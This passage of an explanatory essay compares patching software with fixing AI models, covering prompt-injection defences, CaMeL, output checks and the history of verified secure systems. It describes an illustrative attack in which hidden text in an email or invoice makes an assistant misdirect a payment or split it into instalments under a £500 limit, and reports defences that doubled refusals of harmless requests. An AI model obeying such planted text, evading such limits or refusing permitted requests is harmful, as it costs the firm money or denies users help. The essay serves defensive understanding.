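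Website owners largely avoided a wave of mass break-ins, and by December Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the profession had overreacted. According to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell*, OpenAI emphasised that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. This is an advantage for defenders, but it also gives them more patches to install. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) expects many more disclosures involving several organisations at once, because people are now using AI to search the same basic software.

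### Patching a model

Despite the confusion, PHP's maintainers could identify the faulty code and replace it. Once a website had the new version, those two flaws were gone and nearly everything else worked as before.

If an AI company learns that a certain email makes its model misdirect a payment, it can't just replace a faulty line of code, because the behaviour comes from billions of weights that also produce everything the model does well. The company can train the model on that email and others like it, but three of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had used this approach. In their experience, training on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't protect a model against new ones. Image models have become meaningfully more robust only when a program kept generating new attacks throughout training, and then mainly against the kinds of attack it generated.

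Retraining also changes the model in unintended ways, so the company has to test it again from the start. Adding protection around the model leaves the weights alone but can make it refuse more harmless requests. The strongest defence that Bayoumi and colleagues tested wrapped each request in warnings and had the model check its own answers. With this defence, refusals of harmless requests rose from 10 to 20 percent on Qwen and from 8 to 26 percent on Llama. The researchers had chosen requests that sounded dangerous, so everyday users would see fewer refusals, but some would still be refused help that the model used to give.

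A company that runs its model on its own computers can at least replace it for everyone in an afternoon. People who have downloaded the weights can keep using the old version, just as a website can keep running an unpatched version of PHP.

The most dependable repair is often made outside the model, as when the building firm removes its assistant's permission to change account numbers. This prevents the harm, but the model still has the flaw, so every other program that uses it needs its own protection.

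### Why verified systems failed to spread

In the 1970s, Roger Schell and his colleagues hoped to end the cycle of attack and repair by proving mathematically that a security kernel was correct. MacKenzie and Pottinger traced what happened. In 1973 a group at SRI, a research institute in California, began work on the Provably Secure Operating System, or PSOS, whose specification filled 400 pages. Seven years later the group reported that the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system", because most of the proof was unfinished. Another team, at the University of California at Los Angeles, verified 35 to 40 percent of a kernel and never finished.

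Verifying code was extremely slow. On one of the few completed projects, specialists verified two to six lines a day, and fewer than 200 people had the skills to do it. At that speed, the 10,000-line kernel of Honeywell's SCOMP computer would have taken one person 7 to 20 years. Digital's kernel for its VAX computers had almost 50,000 statements and would have taken 33 to 100 years.

The Defense Department's official criteria for secure systems, known as the Orange Book, therefore required less. From 1985 its highest grade, A1, required proof that a system's design matched a model of security, such as Bell and LaPadula's, but not proof that the code matched the design. Two leading specialists in automated proof called this a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann of SRI defended it, arguing that proofs about code are irrelevant if the design is wrong, and that a manufacturer would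 be several versions ahead before anyone could prove a whole system correct.

Covert channels like those Lampson had described were a further limit. Designers could block them only by making the computer much slower for everyone, so they settled for limiting how fast information leaked.

The products also sold badly. SCOMP earned the A1 grade in 1985 but found fewer than 30 buyers. Digital began its VAX kernel in 1981, tested it successfully with outside users in 1989, then cancelled it. By then many customers had moved from shared machines to workstations, and export rules made the kernel hard to sell even to American allies. Proof and official evaluation took years, so a secure system was expensive and out of date when it reached the market. Buyers chose cheaper and newer machines, which left fewer customers to share the cost of the next secure one.

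In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary computer, System Z, that responds to any request by moving every file and user to the lowest level of secrecy. He claimed that it would count as secure under Bell and LaPadula's theorem, although anybody could then read everything. Specialists still disagree about whether this refutes the model, but it does illustrate how a valid proof can fail to establish what its readers care about.

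### Rules outside the model

Some designers of AI agents have returned to the idea of a small trusted core, which they put outside the model. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program.

Suppose the building firm's manager asks for payment of the latest timber invoice. The first model receives only her request and writes a short program to find the invoice, read the amount and account number, and pay. A second model reads the invoice and fills in those details, but has no access to tools. The ordinary program carries out the steps and records where each piece of information came from. Before it pays, it checks the firm's rules, which might forbid payment to an account number that came from an email.

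Hidden text in the invoice can still make the second model return the wrong account number, but the rule then blocks the payment. The text also can't add a step to the plan. The guarantee depends on the ordinary program and the rules, so it holds even if the models are easy to fool. The design is less flexible, though, and works badly for a request such as "do whatever this email asks", because the plan then has to come from text that the firm doesn't trust.

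Simpler checks can work in the same way. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of nine sets of chatbot defences against an AI attacker that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

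If those attacks had been independent tries, the result would put the failure rate below about one in 5,000, with 95 percent confidence. That alone would give little assurance against an attacker with a new idea. The stronger reason to trust the check is that its rules are fixed, so no argument in the text can change them. But the defender has to know in advance what a forbidden answer looks like, which is possible for a password but much harder for bad advice.

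### What the new proofs cover

AI has also begun to lower the cost of proving ordinary software correct, which was the main obstacle to doing so. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected this to bring such proofs, known as formal verification, into everyday use. Language models make mistakes, but a program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model can then try again. People have to trust only the checker, not the model that wrote the proof. The checker is a small piece of code that has itself been verified, so the trusted part is about as small as Anderson wanted.

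The labour saved could be large, since people needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, a single operating system kernel. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that proofs could replace the race to patch if they were easy to produce. Galois sells verification, but its argument is sound for the flaws that a proof rules out, since attackers can't exploit flaws the software doesn't have.

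Each proof covers a particular property of a particular program under stated conditions. For example, a proof might show that an image viewer can't crash with a memory error on any file up to a set size. It wouldn't cover larger files or show that the viewer displays the right picture.

Someone could write a similar proof about the software that surrounds an AI model. The building firm might have a proof that its payment program never pays more than £500 without a manager's approval. The assistant could still pay for the rotten timber in four instalments, each within the limit.

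No proof yet covers a model's goals, and writing proofs faster won't be enough to produce one. The first obstacle, which Carlini described, is that nobody can state the intended goal precisely. A program can check a rule like "Never pay an account that isn't on file." But "Do what the manager would want if she knew about the timber" depends on facts outside the computer and on judgements she may not have made yet.

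The second obstacle is that a trained model has no parts designed for particular jobs. People verify a program by reasoning about the parts its programmer designed, but training only adjusts a model's weights until its answers score well. Even if a proof overcame both obstacles, its readers would still have to decide whether the goal it described was the one they meant, the question McLean raised with System Z.
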